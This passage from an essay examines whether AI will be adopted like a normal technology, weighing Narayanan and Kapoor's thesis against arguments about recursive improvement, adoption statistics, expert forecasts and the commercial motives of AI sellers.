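Recursive improvement would also happen under Drexler's proposal. AI services would automate more and more AI research, so progress could become very fast without any system rewriting itself. Together, the services would cover every task, so they could raise growth as much as a single general machine. His proposal is therefore much more an argument about safety and design than one against a new era.

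Drexler was partly right about what followed. Companies sell AI as a service, they often combine several models, and AI research is speeding up while people still direct it. He was less right that specialised systems would do most of the work, since a single language model now writes contracts, code and proofs. Customers also want agents, because they would gladly pay for a system that saves them from choosing and connecting a dozen services for every job. A system that does this well begins to resemble the general agent that Drexler thought unnecessary.

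### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

An AI agent might be able to redesign the workplace around it, which an electric motor couldn't do for a factory. It could read a company's manuals, write software to connect its old databases, and show each employee how to use that software. It could also work with the screens and forms people already use, so the company would have less to rebuild. If much of the delay in adopting AI comes from slow, skilled work, better AI should shorten the delay.

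METR's Ajeya Cotra made a related argument to Narayanan in Asterisk, after he said that a system for booking travel, for example, would need a lot of experience in that particular job. She asked what would happen if AI became better at transfer learning, which means applying what it learns in one field to another. A model could then practise on tasks with plenty of data and use the skill in fields with little. Language models already do this to some extent, and the more they do it, the less experience they need from each new customer.

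Some delays have nothing to do with skill. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that American air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks are obvious. They have also repeatedly found that AI speeds up parts of a job that were not holding it back, because earlier software had already made those parts easy. In law, if both sides can write longer briefs, they may fight harder at the same total cost. Similarly, if a regulator requires an insurer to have a named person approve each large payment, an agent could redesign the whole claims procedure in an afternoon and the approvals would still take as long as before.

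A second reply is that earlier technologies never replaced human labour in general. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a forum discussion, questions whether "normal" is a good word for a world in which human chief executives leave many of their decisions to AI. Earlier machines took over muscle work, and people moved into jobs that needed more thinking. If AI takes over the thinking too, electricity is a poor guide to what comes next. Narayanan answers that the Industrial Revolution also redefined nearly all work, and that people will move into specifying and supervising what AI does. History supports him so far, but he has to assume that machines will not also become good at supervision, which his precedents cannot establish.

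The two camps also disagree about how fast people are adopting AI now. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, about 39 per cent of American adults under 65 used generative AI. Personal computers reached only 20 per cent in their first three years. Narayanan cites a similar figure for AI in his slides, but adds that people use it for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. He estimates that this raises labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 per cent, which implies that people are about a quarter more productive while they are using AI.

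| Measure | Figure | What it tells us |
|---|---|---|
| Users of ChatGPT | 100 million in about two months | How many people tried it |
| American adults using generative AI | About 40% | How many people use it at all |
| Working hours in which people use it | 0.5–3.5% | How much of their work involves it |
| Doctors asking AI to help with a diagnosis | 11% in 2023, 12% in 2024 | How far it has entered serious work |
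| Users choosing a "thinking" model on a given day | Under 1%, almost a year after release | How many use the best version |

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that deployment differs from diffusion, because a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may take years to make much use of it. They add that ChatGPT's growth slowed after the first two months, and that it took about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. Growth later sped up again, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025.

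Narayanan and Kapoor's figure for thinking models also supports the other side. They report that use of those models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically, so one product change removed a barrier that had lasted almost a year. Companies can remove some delays much faster than factory owners could replace their buildings. However, other barriers, such as malpractice law, will not disappear that way, and the share of American firms using AI was still rising only gradually.

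LEAP's experts also expect some technologies to be adopted quickly. According to Wladawsky-Berger, the median expert in 2025 predicted that self-driving cars would provide 20 per cent of American rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 per cent in late 2024. Self-driving fits Narayanan's account of how long a difficult technology can take to become reliable. If the forecast is right, self-driving would also show how quickly people can adopt such a technology once it is reliable.

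### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework since April 2025 but changed several details. In their September 2025 guide, they admitted they had been wrong to dismiss people's feeling that AI is being adopted unusually fast as a cognitive bias. People who adopted the internet had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper and connections faster. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to. Narayanan and Kapoor still think this makes adoption only slightly faster.

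They also said they should have been clearer that "normal" doesn't mean predictable. AI companions and the mental health problems of some chatbot users surprised most observers, while the widespread AI manipulation that many had predicted for elections did not happen. They now want governments to prepare for slow and scattered harms as well as catastrophes.

A larger concession concerns recursive improvement. The 2025 guide says AI researchers were nowhere near it. Only a footnote mentions that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if somebody achieves recursive improvement. By July 2026 this caveat had become part of the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gives recursive improvement as an example. He thinks people should take the possibility seriously,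 but still denies that any achievement in a laboratory could suddenly put everyone out of work.

The exception makes the thesis more honest but harder to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor call the thesis almost tautological and say that a breakthrough tomorrow should not make anyone doubt it. They decline to describe the world of 2035 because they think such scenarios make sense only to people who already expect superintelligence. They do make a few testable predictions, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. They also say that if they are wrong, they will probably be completely wrong.

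Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, offers more general tests. He would see a break with the past if simple scaling trends stopped predicting what models can do, or if AI systems improved their own training without human oversight. Other signs would be harm growing faster than anyone could control it, computing power and energy no longer limiting progress, and jobs, schools and courts being overwhelmed within months instead of adapting over years.

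Evidence from late 2026 suggests that his second test is the closest to being met. AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research, but people still supervised the work. Kirgis and colleagues, from Narayanan and Kapoor's group, tested the limits of such systems in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor list this work in *At a glance* as early evidence that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. The study covers only two cases, though, and by saying "yet" they allow that agents may be able to do such research later.

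Makrehchi also argues that no past transition was a true singularity, because institutions eventually absorbed them all. But he counts the Industrial Revolution among those transitions, and that is what most people think of as a new era. An economy can pass all five of his tests for continuity and still become as different from today's economy as today's is from the economy of 1750.

### What agreement is worth when sellers voice it

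Many of the people who say most confidently that AGI is near also sell AI or the chips it runs on. Jensen Huang's company earns more if its customers believe him, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Jack Clark presented his $44 trillion scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest in *AGI is not a milestone* that the promise of AGI may account for part of AI companies' value, so a bubble might burst without it. A reputation for being ahead also helps a company attract customers and staff.

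Sellers have reason to exaggerate both how important AI is and how soon it will arrive, and their critics have other motives. *AI is not normal technology* (2026) argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make almost the opposite complaint about AGI. They compare it to the alchemists' universal solvent because believers expect it to dissolve all the faults of human institutions. Either wish may explain why someone holds a view, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

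The best way to check for commercial bias is to look for people who would lose little by disagreeing. LEAP's superforecasters have no product to sell, and they raised their estimates of AI's importance more than the experts did. METR's independent estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was also close to the company's own. AI companies have therefore been more accurate about the pace of technical progress than many of the independent experts who doubted them.

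Their claims about society have much less independent support. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, told a conference in November that people were adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable. Narayanan and Kapoor found the same contrast in the record of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*. His 2021 forecast of the next five years was remarkably accurate about the technology, but he later conceded that his predictions about its social effects were mostly in the wrong direction.
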